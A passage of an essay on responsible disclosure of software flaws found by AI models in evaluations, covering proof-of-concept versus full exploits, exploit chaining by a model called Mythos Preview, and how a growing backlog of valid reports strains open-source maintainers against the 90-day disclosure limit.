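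Demonstrating a flaw often doesn't require a complete attack. A small test that triggers the flaw may be enough for a maintainer to find and fix it, and is less useful to an attacker than code that takes over a machine. If the maintainer agrees that the flaw is real and serious, building the rest of the attack adds little.

A complete exploit is more useful when the danger comes from a combination of flaws. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could link several minor flaws into a serious attack, while other models found some of the same flaws but couldn't turn them into a usable exploit. A maintainer who received those flaws as separate reports might reasonably give them all low priority. Running the full chain on a copy of the software would show that they are serious in combination.

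Disclosure gives evaluators a fairly good reason to go beyond capability indicators, since an unproven report can waste a maintainer's time. But it gives them little reason to attack systems in real use, because the maintainer can fix a flaw just as well if the exploit ran against a copy, and evaluators can send the proof privately. They should treat each exploit as dangerous until users have installed the fix, and keep only the copies of it they need.

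### Whether maintainers can keep up

The 90-day limit dates from a time when an expert needed days or weeks to find a serious flaw, which kept the number of reports down. Models have since removed much of that constraint. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reported flaws after receiving a flood of worthless reports written with AI.

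Better models would send fewer worthless reports, but maintainers also need time to handle accurate ones. Suppose a small project can fix five flaws a week and receives eight valid reports. The backlog grows by three a week. After about 21 weeks it holds more than 60 flaws, and a new report waits over 90 days. From then on, a finder who enforces the 90-day limit will publish flaws that the maintainers, despite working steadily, had no chance to fix.

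Maintainers can deal with the most serious reports first, which helps the users most at risk but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. AI developers can help by sending a tested fix with each report, although somebody still has to check that the fix doesn't break anything. Linux maintainers are especially likely to be wary of patches from strangers, because University of Minnesota researchers once sent them deliberately flawed ones. AI developers can also pay for maintainers' time, which seems fair when their evaluations create the extra work.

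Faster patching won't solve the whole problem. Computing reports that Cloudflare concluded this from its own tests and recommends layers of defence that limit how far an attacker can get through an unpatched flaw. This is practical for a company with a security team, but much less so for a small business that depends on its software supplier for updates.

Developers could slow their reports to a pace that maintainers can manage. But the flaws they hold back remain in the software, and another model may find them in the meantime. They would also have to decide which flaws to report first, and the owners affected by the rest wouldn't know that a report had been delayed.
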